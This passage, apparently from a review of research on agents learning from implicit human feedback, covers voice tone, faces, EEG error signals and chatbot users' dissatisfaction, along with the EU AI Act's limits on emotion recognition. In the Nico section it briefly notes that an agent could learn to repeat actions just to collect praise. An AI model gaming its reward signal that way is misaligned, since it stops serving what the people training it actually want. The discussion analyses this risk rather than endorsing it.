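The robot classified most of the missed prohibitions as neutral speech and the rest as attempts to get attention, but none as praise. Breazeal and Aryananda had aimed for this, because a robot that mistakes a scolding for praise learns the opposite of what the person meant, while one that misses the scolding learns nothing from it.

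The visitors also adjusted their voices to suit the robot. Kismet lowered its head and frowned when it detected a prohibition, and people who saw no frown tried again with a lower or louder voice until one appeared. Several then felt guilty. The frown makes the robot easier to scold on purpose, but it doesn't help with someone who mutters at the lights and isn't watching for a reaction. A mutter is also much closer to the weak prohibitions, which the software mostly missed.

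### Why acted speech gives misleading results

Much of the early research on emotion in speech used a few actors who read prepared sentences in an angry, sad or happy voice. An actor told to sound angry produces a clear example with an undisputed label. Everyday annoyance is often faint, mixed with other feelings and open to interpretation, so a detector that does well on actors may do much worse in ordinary conversation.

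Batliner (2003) compared acted speech with speech from people who believed they were talking to an automatic system, and found that prosody became a less reliable sign of emotion as the setting became more realistic. Combining prosody with other signs of trouble in the conversation, such as repeated requests, gave better results. Ang and colleagues' data also show part of this loss of reliability. Accuracy with prosody and repetition rose from 75 to 80 percent when they kept only the utterances on which the labellers had agreed from the start, because this removed the hard cases.

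Similarly, Austermann and Yamada report in *Learning to Understand Expressions of Approval and Disapproval through Game-Based Training Tasks* that what people said to a robot dog while using it differed from what they would have recorded for it beforehand. They therefore trained the robot through simple games, such as matching pictures, in which the right moves were known in advance. The robot could make a wrong move on purpose and record how its owner disapproved. The game labeled each recording as approval or disapproval, so nobody had to transcribe or interpret it, and the robot could learn its owner's own mixture of words, tone and touch. In an earlier study, they had found that speech made up 78 percent of people's feedback to the robot and touch 21 percent.

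### Comparing speakers with themselves

A high-pitched voice may simply be someone's normal voice. Detectors therefore work better if they measure how far an utterance departs from the speaker's usual level. The standard way to do this is a z-score:

$$z = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $x$ is the measurement, $\mu$ is the speaker's average and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, or how much the speaker normally varies. Suppose Anna's pitch averages 200 hertz with a standard deviation of 30, and Ben's averages 120 with a standard deviation of 10. Both complain to the lighting assistant, Anna at 210 hertz and Ben at 150. Anna's voice is higher, but her z-score is only 0.3 while Ben's is 3, so Ben's pitch is more unusual for him than Anna's is for her.

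The baseline has to come from a moment when the person is calm. Knierim and colleagues asked participants to read a paragraph aloud for about 30 seconds before the experiment. Ang and colleagues estimated each caller's pitch range from the first five utterances of the call and found this nearly as good as using the whole call, since few callers were frustrated that early. A voice assistant at home could build a much longer record, but if it regularly made someone angry, their angry voice would become part of the baseline and seem normal.

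Baselines don't correct for every difference between speakers. Ang and colleagues left non-native speakers out of their study, partly because those speakers tolerated the system's failures much better than native speakers did. A detector that treated their patience as satisfaction would overrate the service they were getting.

### Using tone as a reward

Kim and Scassellati (2007), in *Learning to refine behavior using prosodic feedback*, used a tutor's tone of voice to teach a humanoid robot called Nico to wave. Nico could choose from nine waves, each a back-and-forth movement of the elbow with a particular size and speed. After each attempt the tutor spoke, and the software compared 15 features of the voice with stored examples of the same tutor's approving and disapproving speech. It then classified the new speech as approving or disapproving based on the majority of the three most similar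 examples.

The robot then updated its estimates by *Q-learning*, a standard reinforcement learning method:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the robot's current estimate of the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$. The reward $r$ might be +1 for an approving tone and −1 for a disapproving one. The next term is the discounted value of the best action available in the following state $s'$, and $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate moves. If all estimates start at 0 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, one disapproving "no" lowers the estimate for that action to −0.1.

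Nico learned the wave its tutor wanted, which showed that tone alone could direct learning. The demonstration was small, with a single tutor who was deliberately teaching and whose voice the software had already been trained on. Q-learning also counts future rewards, so on a longer task Nico could learn to repeat actions just to collect praise, like the virtual dog that paced back and forth.

Other systems ignored tone and relied on words. Tenorio-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010) used spoken comments for *reward shaping*, adding rewards to those the task already provides so that the agent learns faster. According to Knierim and colleagues, the system had a vocabulary of about 250 words, some with fixed values, such as +50 for "excellent" and −50 for "terrible". Fixed values are easy to check and don't depend on the speaker's baseline, but the agent would still receive +50 if the speaker said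 "excellent" wearily.

Knierim and colleagues studied whether tone adds anything to the words. They put 28 people into pairs. One person in each pair, the teacher, watched a character move around a grid, where it had to collect a nut and take it to a squirrel without hitting bombs. Teachers could say only "yes" and "no", and were told to speak as they would to a two-year-old. They believed a learning program was listening to their tone, but the other participant was steering the character without knowing the task.

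Thirteen of the 14 teachers said "no" significantly louder than "yes", and seven used a different pitch for the two words. These differences help tell approval from disapproval, but the words already did that. A teacher's tone would add information only if it showed *how* good or bad a move was.

The researchers therefore compared the prosody with each move's advantage. They calculated advantage relative to the best possible policy, so a perfect move has an advantage of 0 and any other move has a negative one. COACH uses the agent's current policy instead. Loudness and energy were significantly correlated with advantage for only three of the 14 teachers, and pitch for only one. The coefficients were about 0.15 to 0.25, where 1 is a perfect match, and one teacher showed the reverse pattern. There was no significant relationship across the whole group.

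Even these weak correlations may overstate what tone contributes. Knierim and colleagues multiplied the measurements for every "no" by −1 before comparing them with advantage, so a teacher who said "yes" to good moves and "no" to bad ones in a completely flat voice would still have produced a positive correlation.

They also trained a version of TAMER on recordings from four of the sessions, using the teacher's prosody to set the size of each reward. For three of the four teachers, this version chose the best action in significantly more situations than a version trained on the words alone. The average difference was not significant, which is unsurprising with only four teachers.

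Pitch was more informative in the second experiment, in which one person played three Atari games, saying "yes" when things were going well and "no" when they weren't. A higher-pitched "yes" tended to go with larger gains, and a higher-pitched "no" with larger losses. The correlations were significant in two of the games. The strongest was −0.77, for "no" in the submarine game *Seaquest*.

The researchers used this pattern to help a program learn a reward function from the recorded play. For two stretches of play, $m$ and $n$, that came with the same word, they calculated

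$$\frac{1}{t_0 + |p_m - p_n|} \cdot \frac{1}{1 + |R_m - R_n|}$$

where $p$ is the pitch, $R$ is the total reward the program predicts and $t_0$ is a small constant. Training pushes this number up, which brings the two predicted rewards closer together. The push is stronger when the pitches are similar, so two equally shrill cries of "no" should end up with similar predictions.

Agents trained with this addition scored higher in all three games, rising from 414 to 663 points in *Ms. Pac-Man*, for example. But they were compared only with a program that had no access to speech, not with one that used the words alone, so there is no way to tell how much of the gain came from pitch.

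People who know they are teaching use expressive voices without being told to. In *How people talk when teaching a robot*, Kim, Leyzberg and colleagues let people talk freely to a robotic dinosaur as it chose toy buildings to knock down. People spoke to it with intense emotion, changed how they spoke depending on how well it had done so far, and often began before it had finished an action. So the problems of shifting standards and early reactions apply to voices as well as to key presses. Someone may sigh at the first mistake and shout at the tenth even if the tenth is no worse, and an agent that treats volume as the size of the penalty will wrongly learn that the tenth was worse.

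### Legal limits in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban, which has applied since February 2025, would cover some of these systems. One of the legislators' reasons was that people express the same emotion differently across cultures and situations, and even one person expresses it differently at different times. This fits the difficulties researchers have had with voices.

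The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, including the voice and face, and it counts satisfaction as an emotion. Software may detect a raised voice or a frown, but inferring from either that the person is angry counts as emotion recognition. A system that turned a worker's sighs into a dissatisfaction score would therefore probably fall under the ban.

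The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the ban exclude the analysis of emotion in written text, because what someone writes is not biometric data. Inferring emotion from the way a person types, however, would count as biometric. A company could therefore let a coding assistant learn from its developers' typed complaints, but not from displeasure it detects in their voices. Under the guidelines, a call centre may not use voice analysis to track its employees' emotions, but the ban does not stop it from tracking its customers' anger.

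Outside workplaces and schools, the Act permits emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk. High-risk systems are subject to duties such as risk management, documentation and human oversight, which had not yet taken effect by October 2026. Organisations that use emotion recognition must also inform the people exposed to it. A voice assistant that learned from its owner's sighs at home could therefore be legal, but the owner would have to be told. The owner might then start to sigh on purpose, which would make the feedback explicit rather than implicit.

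## Can an agent learn from faces or brain signals?

Someone who sees the wrong lights dim may just roll their eyes, which a microphone would miss. A camera could record the eye-roll, and scalp electrodes might record a response even if the face never moved. To learn from either recording, an agent must turn it into a reward.

### What a smile can mean

Cui and colleagues point out that a smile can express satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration, so the simplest approach, scoring a smile as +1 and a frown as −1, may misread some smiles. They cite Hoque, McDuff and Picard (2012), who studied how to tell frustrated smiles from delighted ones. Cui and colleagues' own participants watched a simulated taxi earn and lose money for them. They smiled often, but their smiles had no strong link to either gains or losses. Frowns tended to follow losses, and nods tended to follow gains.

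Researchers also disagree about what facial expressions are for. On the traditional view, they reveal emotions, so a scowl is evidence of anger. Crivelli and Fridlund (2018) argue that they are tools for social influence. A scowl might then be a way to get someone to stop, whatever the scowler feels. That would suit a learning agent, which needs to know what the person wants changed rather than how they feel. But an expression's meaning would then depend on the situation and on who is watching. Someone alone with a lighting assistant has nobody to influence, so they may not scowl even if the lighting bothers them.

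Spontaneous expressions can also be faint and last less than half a second. Software trained on acted or exaggerated faces may miss them, much as detectors trained on actors' voices do worse on everyday speech.

### Fixed values and learned values

Some systems give each facial expression a fixed value. In an experiment that Li and colleagues describe, Broekens converted a person's expressions into predefined numbers and added them to a robot's ordinary task reward. Nine stickers on the person's face helped the software track it. The robot learned faster than one without the extra reward. In 2018, Arakawa and colleagues introduced DQN-TAMER, which used ready-made software to classify the trainer's emotion and a fixed rule to turn it into feedback for a TAMER agent. A fixed rule needs no training data from the user, but Cui and colleagues object that DQN-TAMER's rule was not adjusted to suit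 the task. A rule that counts happiness as approval may also count a frustrated smile as approval.

An agent can instead learn what a particular person's expressions mean. *Face valuing* (Veeriah, Pilarski and Sutton, 2016) tested this on a simulated task inspired by artificial arms. The agent had to choose a grip for an object and then move towards it. If the user disliked the grip, they pressed a button, which gave the agent a reward of −5 and sent it back to choose again. All other rewards were 0.

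Software tracked 23 points around the user's eyebrows and mouth. With a method similar to Q-learning, the agent learned a value for each action given the positions of those points. If button presses often followed when it moved forward while the user looked sad, it learned a lower value for moving forward at a sad face, so nobody had to specify that a sad face was bad.

The hardest test had 15 rounds, each with a new object. The user pressed the button about 137 times on average when the agent could use their face, compared with 624 times when it had only the button. The face-reading agent learned to keep switching grips until the user looked pleased and then move forward. Since it received no information about the object or the grip, it never learned which grips suited which objects, and it would have no basis for choosing a grip if the user looked away.

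The test also favoured the face-reading agent because the other agent identified each object by a separate label, so it couldn't apply what it learned about one object to another. With only two grips to choose from, the button-only agent did better. All the results came from one well-trained user. Veeriah and colleagues had told this user to show pleasure or displeasure through simple, repeatable expressions, which makes the expressions explicit feedback.

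Li and colleagues recorded the faces of far more people. At a science museum in Amsterdam, 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 trained TAMER agents to play the video game *Infinite Mario*. The researchers told some of them that their facial expressions and key presses would both train the agent. Only the key presses actually did, because software could not interpret faces accurately enough in real time in such a setting. The researchers later used data from 498 visitors to build a neural network that predicted, from a person's face around the time of a key press, whether the feedback was positive or negative.

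The predictions were more accurate for people who thought their faces counted, because they exaggerated their expressions. Competition between trainers also made their faces more expressive. In a simulation, an agent could learn from the predicted feedback alone. However, the network was trained on moments when people were giving feedback. Recognising a reaction at any other moment, or telling it apart from a smile at a relative in the same room, is harder. The exaggeration also suggests that spontaneous expressions would be less clear than deliberate ones.

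### Learning from people who were not asked to teach

Cui and colleagues designed EMPATHIC for people who are not trying to teach. Without key presses, the software has no labels showing whether a face expresses approval. Cui's team solved this by making people care about a task whose rewards the team already knew.

Seventeen people, mostly computer science students, watched the simulated taxi drive around a grid. It earned $6 for picking up a passenger, and lost $1 for hitting a roadblock and $5 for hitting a parked car. Each participant received $12 in poker chips, paid $4 to lease the taxi for each of three rides, and exchanged the remaining chips for a gift card at the end. They could also choose their taxi. This choice affected only the taxi's appearance, but it might make them care more about how well the taxi did.

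The taxi was not learning. It headed for passengers, roadblocks or parked cars at random and sometimes switched targets halfway, because the researchers thought surprising people would provoke more reactions.

Before relying on software, the six researchers tested whether they could interpret the faces themselves. Each watched recordings of all 17 participants beside a version of the game in which coloured masks hid what the objects were, and then ranked the three types of object by reward. They scored each ranking with Kendall's τ (tau), which compares the objects in pairs:

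$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the right order} - \text{pairs in the wrong order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

A perfect ranking scores 1, a reversed one scores −1, and random guessing averages 0. Swapping only the roadblock and the parked car leaves two of the three pairs in the right order, for a score of 0.33. The researchers averaged 0.209, or about 60 percent of pairs right, and one scored below zero. Only the best, who scored 0.569, or 78 percent, did significantly better than chance, so the faces did contain useful information, but most of the researchers struggled to extract it.

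OpenFace, a face-tracking program, first measures head position and facial movements in each video frame. A further calculation detects the rhythm of nods and head shakes. A neural network, the reaction mapping, then takes a short stretch of these measurements and estimates the probability that the event was worth each of +6, −1 and −5. The network receives no information about the game, so in principle it could work on reactions to a different task.

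Reactions mostly began between 2.8 seconds before an event and 3.6 seconds after it, so some people reacted in anticipation. The researchers tried many time windows within that range. The best one started at the event, which fits the finding that frowns and nods most often began about 1.5 seconds later.

### From uncertain reactions to a decision

A single face is weak evidence, so the agent combines many. There are six ways to assign the three rewards to the three types of object. The agent starts by treating all six as equally likely and updates their probabilities after each event:

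$$P(m \mid q, x) \propto P(q \mid x, m)\,P(m)$$

Here $m$ is one of the six assignments, $q$ is the event and $x$ is the person's reaction. The agent multiplies the probability of each assignment by the network's probability for the reward that assignment gives the event. It then rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose the taxi picks up a passenger, and the network looks at the person's face and gives +6 a probability of 50 percent, −1 a probability of 30 percent and −5 a probability of 20 percent. The taxi then hits a parked car, and the probabilities for +6, −1 and −5 are 20, 30 and 50 percent. These invented numbers change the agent's beliefs as follows:

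| Passenger | Roadblock | Parked car | At the start | After the passenger | After the car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **+6** | **−1** | **−5** | 17% | 25% | 35% |
| +6 | −5 | −1 | 17% | 25% | 21% |
| −1 | +6 | −5 | 17% | 15% | 21% |
| −1 | −5 | +6 | 17% | 15% | 8% |
| −5 | +6 | −1 | 17% | 10% | 8% |
| −5 | −1 | +6 | 17% | 10% | 6% |

The correct assignment, in bold, is already ahead after two uncertain readings, although the network was only 50 percent sure each time.

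On new recordings of the same 17 people, the mapping ranked the objects significantly better than chance. The researchers then tested it live with ten new people. After each reaction, the agent updated the probability of each reward assignment and followed the best policy for the most likely one. It earned more than a random policy would in nine of the ten sessions, and the difference was significant in eight. In seven sessions, the assignment with the highest final probability led to optimal behaviour. If that means any assignment that gives passengers the highest reward, two of the six qualify, and guessing would succeed about a third of the time.

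These sessions took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, in the researchers' homes, with their friends as unpaid observers. The lack of pay probably weakened the reactions, so the mapping might work better under proper conditions, but ten friends are a small and unusual sample.

Cui and colleagues also applied the mapping to a real robot arm that sorted objects into a recycling bin, earning +2 for a can and −1 for anything else. Fourteen of the original participants watched it. The researchers averaged the mapping's positivity scores for their faces during each of eight movements, then ranked the movements by that average. The ranking matched the true one with a τ of 0.70 (p = 0.034). This shows some transfer to a new task, but the researchers did not test the mapping on new people, and they pooled the reactions of the whole group, whereas a household robot would usually have only one or two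 people to watch.

The taxi agent was also given the three kinds of event that mattered and the three possible rewards, so it only had to match them up. The lighting assistant would have no such list. When the researchers tried to predict other quantities at every time step, including an action's advantage, which feedback is assumed to measure in COACH, their networks did no better than always predicting the average. They suspect this is because neighbouring moments look almost identical on video but carry different labels.

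Even with distinct events, the mapping was poor at separating bad events from worse ones. People's reactions to losing $1 and losing $5 had very similar timing. In one test, the researchers started the agent with a 90 percent belief in the assignment that swaps these two penalties. Of the six starting beliefs they tried, this was the hardest to correct.

### Reactions outside the laboratory

EMPATHIC's participants sat in an isolated room and watched the agent closely. In *Signal or 'Noise'*, Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026) recorded reactions in a much less controlled setting, a university hallway where a robot arm made coffee for about three weeks. They programmed the arm to make occasional mistakes, such as not putting a cup under the machine, and it also made unplanned ones. They analysed 39 visits by 49 people, which included 43 errors.

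People reacted to the robot's mistakes in many ways, but they also reacted to each other, their phones and their surroundings. Groups produced more signals of every kind, relevant or not. Laughter accompanied 35 percent of the errors, so a robot that treated laughter as approval would have rewarded itself for about a third of its mistakes. Laughter also occurred in 33 percent of visits at times when nothing had gone wrong. The similarity of these figures doesn't show that laughter was unrelated to errors, because a visit lasted more than five minutes on average and gave people far more time to laugh than a single error did.

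Speech helped resolve some of the ambiguity, because people sometimes volunteered information about what had gone wrong. The robot did not use any of these signals during Stiber and colleagues' deployment, so the study shows what signals a learning system would receive, but not whether it could learn from them.

A fixed camera also loses sight of people's faces when they turn away. Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025), in *Why the face?*, avoided this problem with a neckband whose infrared cameras point up at the wearer's chin and cheeks. After the wearer has spent about five minutes copying movements from a video, software reconstructs the rest of the face from that angle. The researchers showed people ten short videos of robots failing, ten of people failing and ten with no failure. With data from 25 viewers, they trained models to detect when someone was watching a failure. The neckband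 data gave better results than data from OpenFace, the program EMPATHIC relies on, and the models worked especially well on people whose data was in the training set.

The models did not distinguish human failures from robot failures, so a robot that used them might mistake its owner's reaction to a colleague dropping a cup for a reaction to its own error. The labels also came from the videos rather than from the viewers, so a viewer who missed the mistake, or found it too trivial to react to, would still count as an example of a reaction. *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* (2025) similarly criticises earlier research on robot failures for not checking whether users perceived the failures as failures.

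### Error signals in the brain

Brain signals could avoid some of these problems. When a person notices an error, the voltage on their scalp briefly dips. Electroencephalography (EEG) can record this dip, called the error-related potential (ErrP), through electrodes in a cap. It takes no effort, and it occurs even when the person is only watching someone or something else make the mistake. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback*, Xu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) suggest that the ErrP could let disabled people give feedback when they have no other way.

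Xu and colleagues had people watch software play three simple games, including one in which it had to find its way through a maze. The software moved every 1.5 seconds. To decide whether a move had produced an ErrP, they did the following:

1. Filter out frequencies that are too low or too high to be useful.
2. Cut out the 800 milliseconds after the move, and compare them with the 200 milliseconds before it.
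3. Average the person's responses to moves known to be wrong, and do the same for moves known to be right. This gives two templates. Combine the electrodes in the way that makes the signal stand out best from the background.
4. Measure how the new response varies together with the templates, and use the result to classify the move as right or wrong.

The averages in the third step show the dip clearly because unrelated brain activity cancels out over many moves. A learning agent has to judge each move from a single noisy response. It largely avoids the credit assignment problem, though, because the response comes within a known fraction of a second, before the next move.

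The third step also makes ErrPs laborious to use. Brain responses vary between people, and the signal changes if the electrodes sit differently. A new user therefore usually has to watch many moves that the researchers have already labelled as right or wrong before the system can learn from the user's brain signals. If nobody has solved the task yet, those labels do not exist.

Xu and colleagues worked around the lack of labels by training the decoder on one game and using it on another. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the decoder gives a randomly chosen error a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct move. Guessing scores 0.5. In the maze, a decoder trained on the maze itself scored 0.89, one trained on a simpler game in which the software had to catch a falling egg scored 0.81, and one trained on the third game scored only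 0.69. The user still needs a calibration session, but it can use an easy task with known answers.

### Learning from a decoder that makes mistakes

Xu and colleagues say they recruited five people but report the maze decoder's accuracy for twelve. On average, the decoder detected 73 percent of wrong moves and correctly classified 70 percent of right ones. For comparison, online workers labelled moves in a maze by pressing keys. After the researchers excluded the least active workers, the rest detected only 53 percent of wrong moves at the same speed. But workers at home may pay less attention than volunteers wearing an electrode cap, so some of the difference may come from motivation rather than the brain signals.

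The decoder's flags become less reliable as an agent improves because, as with the detector for annoyed callers, a larger share of flags are false alarms when errors are rare. If the agent makes 20 mistakes in 100 moves, 38 percent of the flags are right, but only 11 percent are right if it makes 5.

In Xu and colleagues' first method, the agent receives a penalty whenever the decoder detects an ErrP. This method required about 2,070 responses per person, which would take 52 minutes at one move every 1.5 seconds. They say the feedback arrives while the agent learns, but each person spent less than 15 minutes on a game. They may therefore have reused recorded responses instead of having people watch throughout.

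Their second method needs only about 500 responses, or 13 minutes of watching. The person sees 10 or 20 complete games before the agent starts to learn, so they never watch the agent itself. The researchers then assume that the person has a policy of their own in mind, and that they would choose good moves more often than bad ones:

$$\pi_h(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q_h(s,a)/\alpha}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q_h(s,a')/\alpha}}$$

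$Q_h(s,a)$ is the value the person is assumed to place on move $a$ in state $s$, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly they prefer better moves. A neural network learns values that make moves without an ErrP likely and moves with one unlikely. Because the policy is probabilistic, a single false alarm does not rule out a good move. If the decoder wrongly flags a move once but passes it three times, the move still gets a fairly high value.

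The researchers convert these values into an extra reward, $r_a$, and add it to the game's own reward, $r_e$, with a weight that shrinks with the number of games played, $n$:

$$r = r_e + 3e^{-n/80}\, r_a$$

The weight is 3 at the start, about 1.1 after 80 games and 0.15 after 240. The brain signals therefore guide the agent mainly when it has learned least, and the game's score guides it later. This limits the damage from wrong labels and suits a decoder whose flags become less reliable as the agent improves. With this method, the agent learned the maze 2.25 times as fast as without brain signals.

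The decoder detected 77 percent of the wrong moves that took the software to a new square, but 72 percent of those that left it where it was. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that some errors provoke a stronger brain response than others. If so, an agent that learns from ErrPs would get less help when its mistake is to do nothing.

### Robot arms and recorded brain signals

Two studies from 2025 moved on to robot arms and used the decoder's probability of an error directly as part of the reward. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Kim, Shin and Lee (2025) trained a simulated arm to pick up a can and carry it past obstacles. The arm received a reward of $1 - p$, where $p$ was the probability of an ErrP, on top of rewards for success and penalties for collisions. Late in training it succeeded 39 percent of the time, compared with 0 percent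 for an arm without the brain signals and 54 percent for one with a detailed hand-designed reward.

The brain signals came from 12 people who had watched a real robot in an earlier experiment by Ehrlich and Cheng. For each person, the researchers trained a decoder on the other 11 people's signals, so it doesn't need to be calibrated to a new user. Accuracy was typically between 70 and 90 percent, though for some people it was barely better than chance.

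But none of the 12 had seen the simulated arm, and the study does not explain how the researchers matched the recorded responses to its actions. If they played back an error response whenever the arm made a mistake, they had already decided what counted as a mistake, and the brain signals only added noise to that decision. If they played back responses regardless of what the arm did, the signals contained no information about its actions. Either way, the arm did not learn from anyone's judgement of what it did.

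Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, used the same recordings with a simulated arm, so the same doubt applies. They changed the reward to

$$r = r_{\text{env}} + \alpha\,(0.5 - p)$$

where $r_{\text{env}}$ is the reward from the task and $\alpha$ is the weight of the brain signal. An uncertain decoder, with $p$ near 0.5, now has almost no effect, and a confident one can add or subtract up to half of $\alpha$.

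| Weight of the brain signal | Success rate | Average collisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 2.54 |
| 0.1 | 33% | 2.98 |
| 0.2 | 30% | 3.74 |
| 0.3 | 37% | 2.41 |
| 0.4 | 26% | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 1.86 |

The success rates had standard deviations of 32 to 45 percentage points, so small differences between weights mean little. The paper concludes that moderate weights reduced collisions, but average collisions rose at two of the three moderate weights. Kim, Shin and Lee, by contrast, had found that learning went best at the highest weight they tried, 0.7. It is unclear from these studies how much weight to give the signal.

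At a weight of 0.5, the arm had the fewest collisions but also the fewest successes. Kim, Shin and Jang suggest that such strong feedback made it too cautious to do the task well.

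## How is dissatisfaction recognised in what people write to a chatbot?

A user's reply to a text chatbot often shows whether the last answer helped, even though the chatbot can't detect sighs or frowns. The chatbot's operator usually has the whole conversation on record, so nobody has to wear a sensor cap or sit in front of a camera.

### Five kinds of feedback

*Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) sorts such replies into five classes, four negative and one positive. The examples below are invented replies from a user who has asked for a pasta recipe for two people.

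| Class | Example | Cases found |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating or rephrasing the request | "Give me a pasta recipe that serves two" | 37 |
| Pointing out an error, with a correction | "No, I wanted it for two, not six" | 18 |
| Pointing out an error, without a correction | "That's wrong" | 13 |
| Asking for clarification | "Are you sure that's enough pasta?" | 24 |
| Praise | "Great, thank you!" | 9 |

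The counts come from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations with 25 language models. One of the researchers went through 223 English conversations by hand and found feedback in 77 of them, about a third. They counted only feedback visible in the words. They left out cases where someone moved on to the next question, because that person might be pleased or might have given up.

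A rephrased request is easy to overlook because, read alone, it looks like the start of a new conversation. Only comparing it with the earlier request shows that the user is asking again.

Requests for clarification fall between praise and complaint, since they suggest that the answer was on the right track but incomplete. They are also common, so counting them as negative greatly increases the amount of dissatisfaction a study finds.

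### Follow-ups, new wishes and changed minds

A user told a chatbot that they were interested in how it worked. The chatbot described itself in general terms and invited further questions. The user then asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" Don-Yehiya and colleagues' software classified this as a request for clarification. The researchers considered it a new request, but conceded that it might mean the first answer had left something out.

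Students' messages to ChatGPT show the same difficulty. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) separates repairs, which correct a misunderstanding ("no i mean without using boolean"), from follow-up requests ("can you elaborate more on 2"). The student who made the follow-up request may have found the whole list useful and wanted more detail, but a detector could easily count the message as a request for missing information, and therefore as negative.

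Users also add conditions they didn't mention at first. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan. The second message looks like a correction, but the first recipe was a reasonable answer to the question. The researchers used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to judge whether each piece of feedback contained a lesson that should apply to everyone who asks the same question. It judged that only 47.9 percent did. A person checked 165 of these judgements and considered 86 percent correct. The remaining feedback could still help a system that learns one user's tastes, but a chatbot that treated it as general advice might start giving vegan recipes to everyone who asks for pasta.

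A change of mind is even harder to recognise. Suppose a user asks for a formal letter, decides it is too stiff for a friend and types "less formal". If they had asked for an informal letter, the same words would be a justified complaint. Software can tell these cases apart by checking the original request. But if the user asked only for "a letter", they may have wanted an informal one all along and forgotten to say so, or they may have changed their mind after reading it. The conversation would look the same either way.

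A single message can also contain both praise and a request. Liu and colleagues quote a user who wrote "Good answer could you please continue from 17 step". They found that only five of 443 messages fit more than one class, and they gave each of those five a single label by a fixed order of priority.

### Keyword lists

The simplest detector looks for particular words. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (Hao, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) uses one to train a system that remembers each user's preferences and chooses which to show the chatbot. If the user's next message contains a word like "incorrect" or "redo", the reward is −1. Words like "thanks" and "continue" give a reward of up to +1.

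The system then checks whether the user is still talking about the same thing. It converts each message into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculates the cosine similarity of two consecutive messages $u$ and $v$:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The similarity score is close to 1 if the messages have similar meanings and close to 0 if they are unrelated. If the score is below 0.2, the system shrinks the reward, because a user who has changed the subject may not be commenting on the last answer.

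Credit assignment is also a problem here, since the fault may lie with the chatbot rather than with the choice of preferences. When the user is clearly unhappy, the system multiplies the update by 0.9 if it retrieved no relevant preference, but by only 0.2 if it did retrieve one, on the assumption that something else went wrong. Without this weighting, the system's record of what each user liked drifted badly.

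Keyword lists need little computation and are easy to check, but they ignore context. A list that includes "incorrect" would penalise the chatbot when a student asks "Which of these statements is incorrect?" Politeness causes the opposite mistake. *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs* (Gooding and Grefenstette, 2025) describes a user who wanted to chat about a television programme. The assistant named the wrong episode, took too long to reply and then failed to find the right one. The user changed the subject and soon left with "Thanks for talking to me", which a keyword list would score as approval.

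Hao and colleagues tested their system with users simulated by language models, so their results do not show how often real people would trigger such mistakes.

### Rubrics learned from rated conversations

In 2024, Lin and colleagues introduced SPUR (Supervised Prompting for User satisfaction Rubrics), which uses a small number of explicit ratings to interpret a much larger number of unrated conversations:

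1. Collect conversations in which the user pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down.
2. Have GPT-4 look for what satisfied users tend to write, and what dissatisfied users tend to write.
3. Have it condense these patterns into two short lists of criteria, called rubrics.
4. Use the rubrics to score new conversations for satisfaction and dissatisfaction.

*Speaking the Right Language* (2025) uses SPUR to study how expertise affects people's experience of a chatbot. It subtracts the dissatisfaction score from the satisfaction score, which gives a result from −100 to 100. SPUR has no neutral category, although many messages express neither satisfaction nor dissatisfaction. *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025) therefore treats a range of scores around zero as neutral to compare SPUR with other methods.

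Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *WildFeedback*, adapted the rubrics to label individual messages in WildChat, a collection of conversations from people who received free access to ChatGPT in exchange for sharing their chats. They used nine criteria for dissatisfaction (DSAT) and nine for satisfaction (SAT). Human annotators also applied the criteria to 50 conversations, and gave these reasons for their DSAT labels:

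| Criterion | What the user does | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Revision | Asks for changes, or repeats a similar question | 50% |
| Factual error | Points out a mistake or contradiction | 19% |
| Negative feedback | Openly expresses dissatisfaction, frustration or anger | 10% |
| Style | Wants a different format, tone or length | 7% |
| Insufficient detail | Wants something more specific | 6% |
| Unrealistic expectation | Refuses to accept what the chatbot can't do | 5% |
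| Ignored | Implies that the answer missed the point | 4% |
| No engagement | Doesn't respond to the chatbot's questions | Under 1% |

The other eight criteria account for every label, so none went to the ninth, which covers users who think the service has got worse. Only a tenth of the labels were for open displeasure, so a detector that looked for angry words would miss most of the dissatisfaction.

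The satisfaction criteria include thanks and praise, but also joking with the chatbot, sharing personal details and following its advice. One criterion, "getting there", covers users who say an answer is improving but are not yet fully satisfied. It accounted for 18 percent of the annotators' SAT labels, so a SAT label does not always mean the user was happy.

Shi and colleagues also address some of the hard cases by instructing GPT-4 to decide, for every message, whether the user is giving feedback, clarifying an earlier request, continuing the task or starting a new topic.

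### Twelve percent or more than half?

GPT-4 applied the DSAT label to at least one message in 9 percent of the 148,715 multi-turn WildChat conversations, and the SAT label in 4 percent. Wang and colleagues, whose DRIFT method trains on the same data, count 88,920 unique conversations, of which 12 percent are DSAT and 5 percent SAT. The smaller total may mean they removed duplicates. In both counts, DSAT is more than twice as common as SAT.

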